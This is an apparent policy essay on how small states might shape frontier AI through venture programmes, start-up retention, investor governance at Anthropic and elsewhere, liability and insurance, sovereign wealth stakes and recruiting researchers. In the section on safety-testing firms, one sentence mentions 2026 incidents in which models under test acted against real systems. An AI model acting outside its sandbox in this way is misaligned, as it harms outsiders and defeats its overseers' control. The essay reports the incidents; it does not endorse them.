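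Yozma also left Israel dependent on foreign capital. Foreigners supplied 71 percent of the investment in Israeli high-tech start-ups between 2015 and 2023, and the government responded in 2024 with a second Yozma to raise the domestic share. The state adds 30 cents to each dollar that institutions such as pension funds put into Israeli venture funds. The institutions can buy out the state's share during the first four years at 1 percent annual interest, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Institutional Program*. By January 2026 about $450 million had gone into eleven funds. The state supplied about $164 million of that, according to Zawya's *Israel says 450mln invested in local VCs to support tech innovation*. Foreigners still made 70 percent of venture investments in 2025.

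### Whether government money helps

One successful programme is weak evidence of how such programmes usually turn out. In *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010) compared 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. They calculated the share of each company's venture money that came from government-sponsored investors, then checked whether the company had gone public or been acquired by 2009. Companies that got some but less than half of their venture money from such investors had more of these exits than similar companies with only private money, while those that got more than half, but not all, had fewer.

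Only private funds with government support produced the benefit. Government-owned funds did not improve a company's chances, even when they took a minority share. Majority stakes did harm mainly in boom years, when private investors had plenty of money. This is a warning for any government that wants to launch a large AI fund of its own now.

Brander and colleagues tested whether governments just pick companies that would have succeeded anyway. They used the general availability of government venture money in each country and year, which affects a company's funding but does not depend on its quality. The pattern remained. They admit that this test cannot settle whether governments become active in particular countries at particular times for reasons that also affect exits.

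The published version of the paper, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015), found that companies with both public and private investors raise more money, and that the extra money accounts for most of their better exit record. Countries with more government venture capital also have more venture-financed companies, so public money seems mostly to add to private money. In Canada, however, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, found signs that government-backed funds displaced private ones and gave their companies less useful help. On balance, the evidence favours governments taking a minority stake in privately managed funds, as Yozma did.

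Exits are an odd measure of success when the goal is national influence. A Finnish start-up that an American company buys at a good price counts as a success in these studies.

### Whether the companies stay

Weik also worked with Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun on the first large study of start-ups that leave Europe. They searched archives by hand for the headquarters history of 11,066 companies that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2014. About 6 percent moved abroad, and 86 percent of those went to the United States. The companies that left were more valuable than average and accounted for 14 percent of the value of all the start-ups in the sample. The figure is 17 percent in the published version, according to TUM's *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*.

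Among companies that later listed their shares, those that had moved to the United States employed on average 56 percent of their workers there and 35 percent in the country where they began, while those that had not moved employed 92 percent at home. Zendesk, a software company, started in Copenhagen in 2007. Two years later, several American funds offered to invest if its three founders moved to the United States. They accepted, and when Zendesk listed in 2014, 339 of its 473 employees worked there.

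Start-ups were about ten percentage points more likely to move if an American fund joined their first round of financing. American funds might prefer companies that already plan to leave, so Weik and his co-authors compared start-ups that were alike in their commercial progress, patents, fundraising and ties to America. The difference was then eleven points. Relocations also peaked in the year of the foreign investment, with no rise beforehand. The researchers still don't claim to have proven that the investment caused the moves, and they treat the estimate as an upper limit. Even at that limit, nine out of ten early American investments brought money into Europe without causing the company to leave.

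The companies seem to move mainly to raise more money. Having an American investor increased the chance of a move by 17 percentage points for start-ups with no revenue, but by only 7 points for those with revenue. In a separate essay, Weik found that start-ups that moved to the United States raised between 72 and 112 percent more money than closely matched ones that stayed, but did not clearly earn more or achieve better exits. This supports using venture policy to keep companies, since better financing at home would remove a reason to leave.

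More recent figures are less alarming. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, puts the relocation rate of venture-backed start-ups at 3.3 to 4.3 percent and finds that 97 percent of those that moved kept some operations at home. This is consistent with the earlier study, because a company with a third of its staff in Denmark has also kept some operations at home. *The new argonauts* (Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack, 2024) puts the worldwide rate at 1.4 percent, but its sample includes American companies, which rarely leave.

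Average relocation rates also understate the losses of small countries. Start-ups left Lithuania at a rate of 7.7 percent and Italy at 1.9 percent, according to Science|Business' *In some cases, partial relocation is unavoidable and may bring benefits*. Lithuania has a much younger venture industry than Denmark or Switzerland, so its rate is only a rough guide to theirs. The same article reports that nearly 30 percent of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. This figure is the most worrying one for a government that wants influence, because a company would have to become very large to matter at the frontier of AI, and the largest companies are the most likely to leave.

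### What Finland kept of Silo AI

A company can also stay in its home country but be bought by a foreign company. Silo AI, which Peter Sarlin founded in Finland in 2017, built AI systems for large firms such as Allianz, Philips and Rolls-Royce. In July 2024 the American chip company AMD agreed to buy it for about $665 million in cash and described it as the largest private AI lab in Europe (AMD, 2024). Sarlin continued to lead the team, but under an AMD vice president.

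Finland gained more from the sale than the price. The Finnish team still does research, and Sarlin has reinvested much of his wealth in or near Finland. His share of the sale was about 2.7 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $240 million), according to Dagens PS's *Finska AI-miljardären tar sitt bolag till Sverige*. He has paid for 13 AI professorships at Finnish universities and in a European research network, as Forum Nordic's *Peter Sarlin building Europe’s agentic AI infrastructure* reports. He has also started new companies, including the defence firm NestAI, which had nearly 50 scientists and engineers when Tech.eu's *PostScriptum launches NestAI to build Europe’s next tech frontier* (2025) covered its launch. A year later it had 230 employees in Finland and €100 million from Nokia and the Finnish state investor Tesi. Much of this would probably not exist if Sarlin had been unable to sell.

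Finland lost control over Silo AI's work and a share in its future profits. AMD bought the company to speed up the use of AI models on AMD hardware, and can change the team's work or close the team without Finland's consent. In May 2025 the state agency Business Finland (2025) awarded AMD Silo AI €15 million to lead a five-year research programme in Finland. Sarlin expects the programme to lead to about €100 million of research and development. That may be a good bargain for Finland, but it is hard to know how much of the work AMD would have funded without the award.

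Finland lost very little influence over frontier AI when AMD bought Silo AI, because the company had almost none. It sold for less than a quarter of the price of one frontier computing cluster. The sale may even have increased Finnish engineers' effect on AI development. If they help AMD's chips compete with those of Nvidia, the market leader, training a frontier model will become a little cheaper for everyone. Finnish ministers did not choose this effect, and people who want slower AI progress would not welcome it.

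### Investment per head

Small countries often look stronger when investment is measured per person. The table uses approximate populations and 2025 investment in AI companies. The figure for Israel comes from the business site CTech, and the others come from the OECD.

| | AI investment received | Per head |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | about $570 |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | about $200 |
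| European Union | $15.8 billion | about $35 |
| China | $13.9 billion | about $10 |
| Israel (broader definition) | $11.8 billion | about $1,200 |

Israel's lead depends partly on how AI investment is defined. CTech's figure covers 89 percent of all investment in Israeli high-tech companies, so it must include many firms that use AI in ordinary software. A fairer comparison is with private American AI investment, a wider measure than venture capital. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) puts this at $285.9 billion, or about $840 per person, still well below Israel's figure.

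The OECD's headline figures cover only the largest recipients, but they still limit how much the other small countries can have received. To match the United States per head, Denmark, Finland and Sweden together would have needed about $12.6 billion. That is four fifths of what the European Union received, including France and Germany, so they almost certainly fell well short.

Singapore would have needed about $3.5 billion and Switzerland about $5.2 billion. Outside the four largest recipients, the rest of the world received only about $21 billion. Together, Singapore and Switzerland would have had to take two fifths of that, ahead of Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the Emirates. One of them might have reached its figure, but probably not both.

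Having many venture investors does not guarantee a country much investment in its own companies. British venture investors put $20.7 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, one and a half times what British AI companies received.

### Start-ups and the frontier

Israel has had venture capital policies for more than thirty years and, by any reasonable measure, attracts a lot of AI investment for its size, but it still has no frontier developer. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of Stanford's AI Index, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 31 from China, five from South Korea, one each from Canada, France and Britain, and none from Israel.

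Venture capital is badly suited to building frontier AI because it spreads money out. Israel's $11.8 billion came from 1,281 funds and other investors and went into about 500 financing rounds, averaging $24 million each. The same sum would buy a frontier cluster and several training runs, but each fund needs a varied portfolio for the reasons in the earlier example, and nobody can order them all to back one developer.

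Supporters of venture policy rightly point out that DeepMind began as a small London start-up, and that a country with more start-ups has more chances of producing a similar company. But larger companies tend to buy successful start-ups, and Google bought DeepMind within four years of its founding.

A small country is more likely to gain influence through a start-up that sells something frontier developers need, such as security software or a way to test models. The country could then have some effect on how safely those developers' models work. But the company would decide what to sell and to whom, and its investors would expect it to accept a good acquisition offer from an American company.

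Most of these programmes also rule out the most direct approach, which is to buy a share in a frontier developer. Yozma's funds had to invest in Israeli start-ups. A government that wants jobs at home has good reason to set such a condition, but it excludes every frontier developer as long as they are all American or Chinese.

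## Whether investors can make AI developers safer

A sovereign wealth fund can buy shares in a foreign frontier developer, which most venture programmes rule out. Funds owned by Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have done so. They invested to make money, but shareholders can often vote and sometimes get a seat on the board, so a small state might hope to use its stake to make a developer more careful. Many people who worry about AI expect investors to make developers less careful, because investors profit from risks that fall mostly on other people.

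### Why investors may prefer the riskier plan

Investors in an AI developer keep the profits if it succeeds, but if its model causes a disaster, most of the victims will own no shares. Limited liability means the investors can lose only what they put in. Developers also compete, so a company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

In a made-up example, a developer must choose between a fast plan and a careful one. Success earns its investors 100, and a serious accident costs outsiders 1,000.

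| | Fast plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chance of an accident | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Expected profit | 20 | 15 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 20 | 5 |
| Expected profit minus harm | 0 | 10 |

The investors choose the fast plan because it is worth 20 to them and the careful plan is worth only 15. The careful plan is better for society as a whole, with a value of 10 rather than 0. This conflict arises even though nobody in the example is malicious or mistaken about the odds.

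Now let the investors bear a share $s$ of the harm. They prefer the careful plan when

$$15 - 5s > 20 - 20s, \quad \text{that is, when } s > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Investors need to bear much of the harm, though not all of it. The alternative is to let someone else decide.

Competition strengthens investors' preference for speed. If a careful developer loses the market to a rival, its investors lose all the profit, while customers get a similar product from the rival. Caution therefore hurts investors more than it hurts society. If the rival is reckless, though, the harm to society goes beyond a delayed product, and this is the usual defence of investing in a developer that takes safety seriously.

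The argument is weakest for harms to the developer or its customers, and much stronger for rare, very large harms to strangers. A company whose chatbot leaks business secrets, for example, will lose customers, so its investors have good reason to pay for security.

Some venture capitalists have also backed companies that promise caution. Adekoya (2025) reviewed the AI investments of four large American venture firms. He notes that Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz helped put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded to develop very powerful AI safely. Adekoya still concludes that profit usually outweighs voluntary safety measures at venture-backed companies, but he infers this from public statements and lobbying and has no evidence from inside the companies.

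### What investors control

Investors in a start-up usually have three kinds of formal power. They may choose a member of the board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. They vote on matters such as mergers and the election of directors. Their contracts may let them veto some decisions, such as issuing new shares. These rights seldom cover how a company tests its models, but the board can insist on tests because it can dismiss the chief executive.

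Anthropic gave its investors little of this power even before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who controlled the company's seven board seats in October 2026. Holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled the other four seats, one of them vacant. Anthropic created the trust so that a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company could choose most of its board.

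Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and gave up almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of shares, which separate ownership from voting power.

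| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | 49.9 percent between them |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, jointly | No | 50.1 percent |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

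An investor who bought every Class A share would still lose any vote in which the founders were on the other side. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The one exception while the founders' share exists is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, in which case its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

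Reports differ on how many of the seven directors the trust can elect. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it elects four. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it elects three alone and nominates a fourth, whom the board's nominating committee must approve. The founders probably control that committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on it. If Head Topics' account is right, the trust can prevent the founders from choosing a majority of the board but cannot choose a majority itself if they object.

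The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company, or replace directors and hope the new board would stop the release. That might work for a decision that takes months, but not for one the company makes in a week.

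### Whether these structures hold under pressure

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that such arrangements would protect the public even if many start-ups adopted them. His summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, covers OpenAI's original structure as well as Anthropic's. He questions the theory behind the structures and does not judge how well the two companies have done, since two cases are too few.

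His main objection is that formal control is only part of control. A developer depends on investors for money, staff for skill and large technology companies for computing power. Any of them can threaten to leave, whatever the developer's charter provides.

In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had full authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him.

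This is good evidence for Weiss's objection, but not a clear case of investors defeating safety. An outside review for OpenAI later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety. A board that stopped the release of a plainly dangerous model might keep the support of more employees.

Anthropic also depends on companies that have no ordinary votes. Amazon owns about 14.7 percent of it and Google's parent, Alphabet, about 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* adds that both companies sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, so it will have to earn or raise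 much more to meet those commitments. A supplier that can slow its data centres, or a lender that can refuse it credit, may have more influence than a shareholder with a tenth of the votes.

Weiss also thinks that independent trustees may make worse decisions. They don't stand to profit, but they know less about the product than the people who build it, and a developer can cause an accident through ignorance as well as greed. Anthropic's trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. They are capable, but they rely on the company for most of what they know about its models.

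OpenAI also capped what its investors could earn, but dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. In the earlier example, capping the profit from success at 50 would reduce the expected profit to 10 for the fast plan and 7.5 for the careful one, so investors would still choose the fast plan. Weiss adds that a cap can make matters worse, because owners who cannot gain from a rise in the company's long-term value have less reason to accept lower profits now for safety.

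The last part of these structures is the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with its stated public purpose. This protects careful directors from shareholders who might sue them for sacrificing profit. Weiss replies that American courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, and that such suits are rare among start-ups.

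Together, the structures mainly protect founders who already want to be careful and do little to make other founders careful. Anthropic's founders also have a large financial interest. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of this, which would leave about $4 billion.

The protection that lets a company ignore shareholders who want faster development also lets it ignore those who want more testing, which is an obstacle for a small state hoping to buy influence.

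### Companies that sell safety

Investors can avoid these problems by backing companies whose product is safety. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, or SAIF, for this purpose. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, describes several of its investments:

- Lucid Computing uses cryptography to show a customer where in the world a model is running.
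- The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents.
- Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend small businesses against attacks.

SAIF has also backed companies working on biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data centre security.

Ralston compares AI safety with air travel and cyber security. He says people fly because flying is safe, and companies do business online because they can buy protection from an industry he values at $300 billion. These comparisons support him for harms that customers notice, but they don't show that a company will pay to protect strangers. Passengers know that they would be among the victims of a crash, and a bank that buys security software is protecting its own money. Air safety also doesn't depend on customers alone, because governments license aircraft and investigate accidents.

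Suppose a start-up offers the made-up developer a tool that cuts the fast plan's chance of an accident from 0.02 to 0.005. The tool prevents expected harm of 15, but if the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, the tool is worth 1.5 to it. The developer will buy the tool at a price of 1 but not at 3, although society would gain from the purchase at any price below 15.

Some safety work has even less chance of finding a customer. Once published, research into why models deceive people helps every developer, so each can wait for another to pay for it. A start-up could keep its results secret and sell them, but then most developers would not benefit. It is also hard to sell a company an independent test that might stop a profitable release. Ralston himself accepts that private investment is unlikely to solve the gravest problems, including loss of control over AI and permanent surveillance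 by authoritarian governments. He wants public money and international cooperation to address these.

Irregular, an Israeli start-up formerly called Pattern Labs, sells safety tests that measure how well frontier models can attack computer systems and how well they resist attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its tests. In 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures. A small country can hope to produce this kind of supplier to frontier developers through its venture policy.

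Irregular's finances also create conflicts of interest. The developers it tests are among its customers, so it could lose business by reporting bad news, as credit-rating agencies could when banks paid them to rate the banks' products. Sequoia, one of Irregular's main investors, also invested in OpenAI in 2021 and owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, both of which Irregular tests. None of this shows that Irregular softens its results, but a government that wanted a fully independent opinion would have to pay for one itself.

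Irregular was also mentioned in connection with the 2026 incidents in which models under test acted against real systems. Regardless of who was at fault, the incidents show that a testing firm can put outsiders at risk too. Its investors are in the same position as those in the example, because they gain from fast growth but do not bear most of the harm from a badly isolated test.

### Liability and insurance

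Courts and insurers can directly increase the share of the harm that investors bear. If the developer had to compensate every victim in full, its expected profit would be 0 under the fast plan and 10 under the careful one, the same as each plan's net value to society. The investors would then choose the careful plan even if they cared only about profit.

A company can pay full compensation only if it has enough assets. A developer with assets of 200 would go bankrupt after an accident that cost 1,000. Its expected payment would be 4 under the fast plan and 1 under the careful plan, leaving investors with 16 and 14, so they would still choose the fast plan. They would choose the careful plan only if the company could pay more than about 333, a third of the harm.

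A government could close this gap by requiring developers to buy insurance. If the insurer knew which plan the developer was following, it would charge at least 20 for the fast plan and 5 for the careful one. But if it could not tell the plans apart and charged everyone 12.5, the developer would earn 7.5 by going fast and 2.5 by being careful. Compulsory insurance would then compensate victims without making accidents less likely. Insurers therefore need tests and inspections to tell careful developers from careless ones, which is why the standards the AI Underwriting Company is working on matter.

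Insurance is also hard to price because frontier AI has no long record of accidents. No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. A victim must usually prove which company's model caused the harm. Liability therefore works best for serious accidents that can be traced to a company and are small enough for someone to pay for.

Within that range it can affect even a company whose founder controls the votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The payment came long after the shareholders' warnings, but other companies can now use the figure in their budgets.

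### How investors lobby on AI law

Investors have a financial reason to oppose such laws, even if they would obey them. In the example, full liability cuts the best plan's profit from 20 to 10, so the investors would gain by spending up to 10 to block it. Society would lose 10 if they succeeded.

Andreessen Horowitz is the most prominent investor to have campaigned on AI law. Adekoya recounts that the firm and OpenAI leaders set up Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes restrictive AI laws. Its backers announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's safety law for frontier developers.

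Andreessen Horowitz argues that strict rules favour large companies over start-ups because large companies can afford lawyers, and that open development lets more people find and fix faults. Its concern about start-ups is reasonable when a law covers everyone who uses AI, but less convincing against laws such as California's, which have a computing threshold that few start-ups come close to.

Other investors take different positions. Ralston wants rules and public research alongside private funds, and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But they do not have a campaign fund of comparable size. A small country that attracts venture capital should expect some of its new investors to lobby its parliament too.

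### Small states as shareholders

Several small, rich states already own parts of frontier developers. The Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, joined the $13 billion round Anthropic completed in September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. GIC helped lead another Anthropic round in February 2026, which Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, also joined. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI in 2024, and later in Anthropic.

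GIC's stake is the best documented. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said GIC bought about 1 percent for more than $4.5 billion. At the offer price, the stake was worth between $11 billion and $15 billion, depending on how one counts the shares. Anthropic names only shareholders with at least 5 percent, so the size of Qatar's stake is not public.

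As investments, these have done very well. As a source of votes, they are worth almost nothing. Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic's own charitable fund have about a third of the shares between them, mostly without votes. If all of GIC's shares are Class A, its part of the general vote is roughly

$$0.499 \times \frac{0.01}{0.67} \approx 0.0075,$$

or three quarters of one percent, against 50.1 percent for the founders. None of the directors whom loops lists represents a state fund.

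The funds do not seem to have asked for more. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) cites a person who said that Qatar's fund liked Anthropic's position in business software and coding, and sees large models as basic infrastructure. Reports of GIC's investment discuss its returns and mention no safety conditions. There is no clear public example of a state shareholder changing what a frontier developer tested or released. Shareholders could have pressed for such changes in private, but anyone who claims that they did should provide evidence.

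GIC's money probably made little difference either. Anthropic had reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion in the 2025 round, but strong demand let it raise $13 billion. In 2026 it increased the size of its public offering and still priced the shares above the planned range. If GIC had stayed out, other investors would almost certainly have bought the same shares, so threatening to withhold its money would have given GIC no leverage.

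In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. He worried that the prospect of further investment might give those states soft power over the company, and wanted to prevent this by keeping the deals purely financial. He evidently thought that a large state investor could gain influence without voting rights.

GIC may have more influence through building data centres than through its shares. In August 2026 it formed a partnership with Anthropic and the Australian investment manager Macquarie to build them. Weiss's point about informal control applies here, since a developer that needs a data centre on time has to keep its partner reasonably happy. GIC could ask for safety terms while negotiating such a project, but once construction started, its own money would be at risk and a delay would hurt both sides.

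Norway's sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, could not join Anthropic's early rounds because its mandate largely confines it to listed shares, but it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies on average. In 2023 it told companies that it expects boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI. It also expects companies to be open about their AI systems and to manage the risks, with human oversight where needed.

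The fund also votes on shareholder proposals, and in 2024 it supported one asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, although more than a third of the votes cast were in favour. The result may have embarrassed Apple's managers, but the proposal concerned disclosure, and Apple was not a frontier developer. Alphabet is a frontier developer, but its two founders hold a majority of the votes. The same is roughly true of Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and of Musk at SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

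Norway's fund does have a better incentive than a venture fund, because an AI disaster would damage the other companies that it owns. Suppose it held 1 percent of the made-up developer and 1.5 percent of every other company, and let $h$ be the part of the outside harm that falls on those companies. By choosing the careful plan over the fast one, the developer would cost the fund 1 percent of the lost profit and save it 1.5 percent of the avoided harm to its other companies. The fund gains if

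$$0.015 \times 15h > 0.01 \times 5, \quad \text{that is, if } h > 0.22.$$

So if more than about a fifth of the harm falls on listed companies, the fund makes more money when the developer is careful. Harm to people in Norway, which a state should also count, strengthens the case for care. Economists call an investor with such broad holdings a universal owner. The founders who hold the votes are far less diversified, so they have less financial reason to be careful.

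A concentrated stake can instead give a government a reason to oppose safety rules. If a strict new law lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, Singapore would lose more than $1 billion on GIC's shares. GIC makes its own investment decisions, and ministers might ignore the loss, but a state with no shares would have no such loss to consider. Norway's broad portfolio creates less of this conflict, since a loss at one company matters less when the rule protects thousands of others in the portfolio.

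### Jaan Tallinn's early investments

An investor's money has more effect when a developer is young and few others want to invest. Tallinn, who became rich as one of the engineers behind Skype, worried about the risk from AI long before most investors had heard of it. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He reasoned that if someone was going to build powerful AI, it should be people who understood the danger, and that an investor could talk to them from the inside.

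Even in 2023, almost nobody wanted to invest in Anthropic, as a partner at Menlo Ventures, which first invested that year, remembers it, according to The Business Times. Spark invested $75 million that year, and its representative joined the board. GIC has not obtained a board seat, though it has invested about sixty times as much since 2025. Early investors were therefore much more likely than later ones to affect whether the company survived and on what terms.

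A small country could also have afforded these sums. The whole 2021 round was less than a third of what the made-up country could spend on basic protection against losing foreign models. But the country would have lacked Tallinn's ability to pick the company. Almost no government investor in 2021 would have put public money into a group of researchers with no product, and a programme that made ten such investments might have missed Anthropic.

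Tallinn's own doubts are a more serious objection, because he invested in two of the most successful developers, DeepMind and Anthropic, and still wasn't sure he had helped. In 2023 he said it was great to have a developer focused on safety, but that founding another developer was also proliferation. Google owns DeepMind, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for the lead. Tallinn's supporters can argue that the field would have had frontier developers anyway, and that at least one of them now has a board whose members must consider the public. Critics can reply that Anthropic's success pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster.

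The disagreement depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done without Tallinn's early investment. They had already left OpenAI, so they would not have been arguing for caution there. If they had gone to universities or research institutes instead, his investment added a strong competitor. If a less patient investor would have financed them a few months later, his investment had little effect on the pace of AI development and may have helped them keep control of the company.

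## Attracting talent, and when it helps safety

A group of researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, so a few people changing jobs can affect AI more than billions of dollars invested later. A small country can also afford to hire researchers. The made-up country that spends $5 billion a year on AI could pay ten of them $500,000 each with a thousandth of that budget. It is much less clear what the country, or anyone else, would gain from hiring them.

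### What a government can offer

A visa is the cheapest tool, since it removes a legal obstacle and costs the government almost nothing. Tax relief raises a researcher's take-home pay at any employer. A government can also raise public salaries, endow professorships or give researchers compute. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* points out that university researchers often lack machines that companies use routinely. A professor who cannot run experiments on large models may prefer a company even at the same salary.

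Several small countries have expanded these offers recently. Since 2023 Singapore has offered a five-year work pass that lets holders work for several employers at once, mainly for people earning at least S$30,000 a month. Denmark has lengthened its tax relief for foreign specialists from three years to seven. In 2025 Norway set aside 100 million kroner, about $10 million, to recruit experienced researchers from abroad. All of these schemes are open to many fields, and none requires work on AI safety.

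### Denmark's tax scheme

The best evidence that such offers work comes from an early version of the Danish scheme. Denmark introduced it in 1992 for foreigners whose contracts began after 1 June 1991. They paid a flat tax of about 30 percent on their earnings for up to three years, compared with about 55 percent for other people with similar pay. To qualify, most had to earn above a threshold, about €103,000 in 2009, that fewer than 1 percent of Danish earners reached.

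Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, used tax and payroll records for everyone living in Denmark. They compared the number of foreigners earning above the scheme's threshold with the number earning slightly less, before and after the scheme began. A booming economy or a more welcoming Copenhagen would have attracted both groups, but only the higher earners got the tax relief. Within about five years, the number above the threshold had doubled relative to the number below, and it stayed at that level.

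Economists express the strength of such a response as an elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in migrants for each 1 percent rise in the share of pay they keep. The scheme raised that share from about 45 to 70 percent, so a doubling implies an elasticity of about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln (0.70/0.45)} \approx 1.6$$

The researchers' own estimates range from 1.5 to 2, which is very large by the standards of tax research. The scheme may have paid for itself. If 100 foreigners paying 55 percent became 200 paying 30 percent, income tax revenue from the group would rise by about a tenth. But employers paid eligible foreigners 5 to 10 percent less before tax than they otherwise would have, which offset some of that gain and passed part of the tax relief to Danish firms.

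Kleven and his co-authors expect tax breaks for highly paid foreigners to draw a larger response in small countries than in big ones, because small countries start with so few of them. This is encouraging for New Zealand or Norway. But most of the migrants would presumably have worked and paid tax elsewhere, and Kleven's team warns that Denmark's gain reduced what other governments could collect. If every small country copied Denmark's scheme, each would forgo revenue and lose much of its advantage over the others.

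The migrants also stayed just 2.35 years on average, and only a quarter stayed for more than three. That is little time to build a research group, and too little to see most doctoral students through to their degrees. With stays this short, a government that wants to keep ten researchers must recruit about four new ones every year. The longer relief that Denmark now offers may help.

The study is weaker evidence about AI. Although Danes know the scheme as the Researchers' Tax Scheme, the study left out researchers because they could use it without reaching the pay threshold. Bankers, athletes and entertainers were overrepresented among the people it covered. An AI researcher may care less about tax than a footballer does, and more about colleagues and computing power. Kleven and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study found no effect on the earnings of highly paid Danes. That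 is reassuring for Danish professionals, but less so for a government that expects foreign talent to make the people around them more productive.

### Why researchers gather in a few places

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) tracks 109,846 inventors in the United States and finds that those who moved to a city with many others in their field then produced more and better patents. The ten largest computer science clusters have 69 percent of American inventors in that field.

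This is a problem for a country trying to recruit a researcher from San Francisco, because if moving to a large cluster makes people more productive, leaving one probably makes them less productive. They lose chance conversations, specialised colleagues and rival employers who would bid for them. A small country can limit the damage by putting its recruits in one city, though members of parliament from other regions will want some of them too. Moretti measured patents, however, so his result may not apply to AI safety research, where a useful finding often leads to a published paper and no patent.

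### Where AI researchers live and where they come from

Small countries already have many AI researchers for their size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "AI authors and inventors", people whose papers, models or other published work a data company could trace. The count leaves out China.

| | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 10,000 | 110 | +0.3 |
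| Singapore | 6,600 | 110 | −2.6 |
| Sweden | 8,500 | 81 | −0.6 |
| Finland | 4,400 | 78 | −1.1 |
| Denmark | 3,900 | 65 | +2.1 |
| Israel | 5,200 | 52 | −1.9 |
| United States | 220,500 | 65 | +26.0 |

The net flow is the number of people who moved in minus the number who moved out, as a 12-month rolling average. Stanford HAI does not state the unit, but the unrounded values are all multiples of a twelfth, so they are probably people per month. Switzerland would then have gained three people in 2025, Denmark 25 and the United States 312, while Singapore would have lost 31. These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands already there, so most of Switzerland's lead must come from people who trained there or arrived in earlier years.

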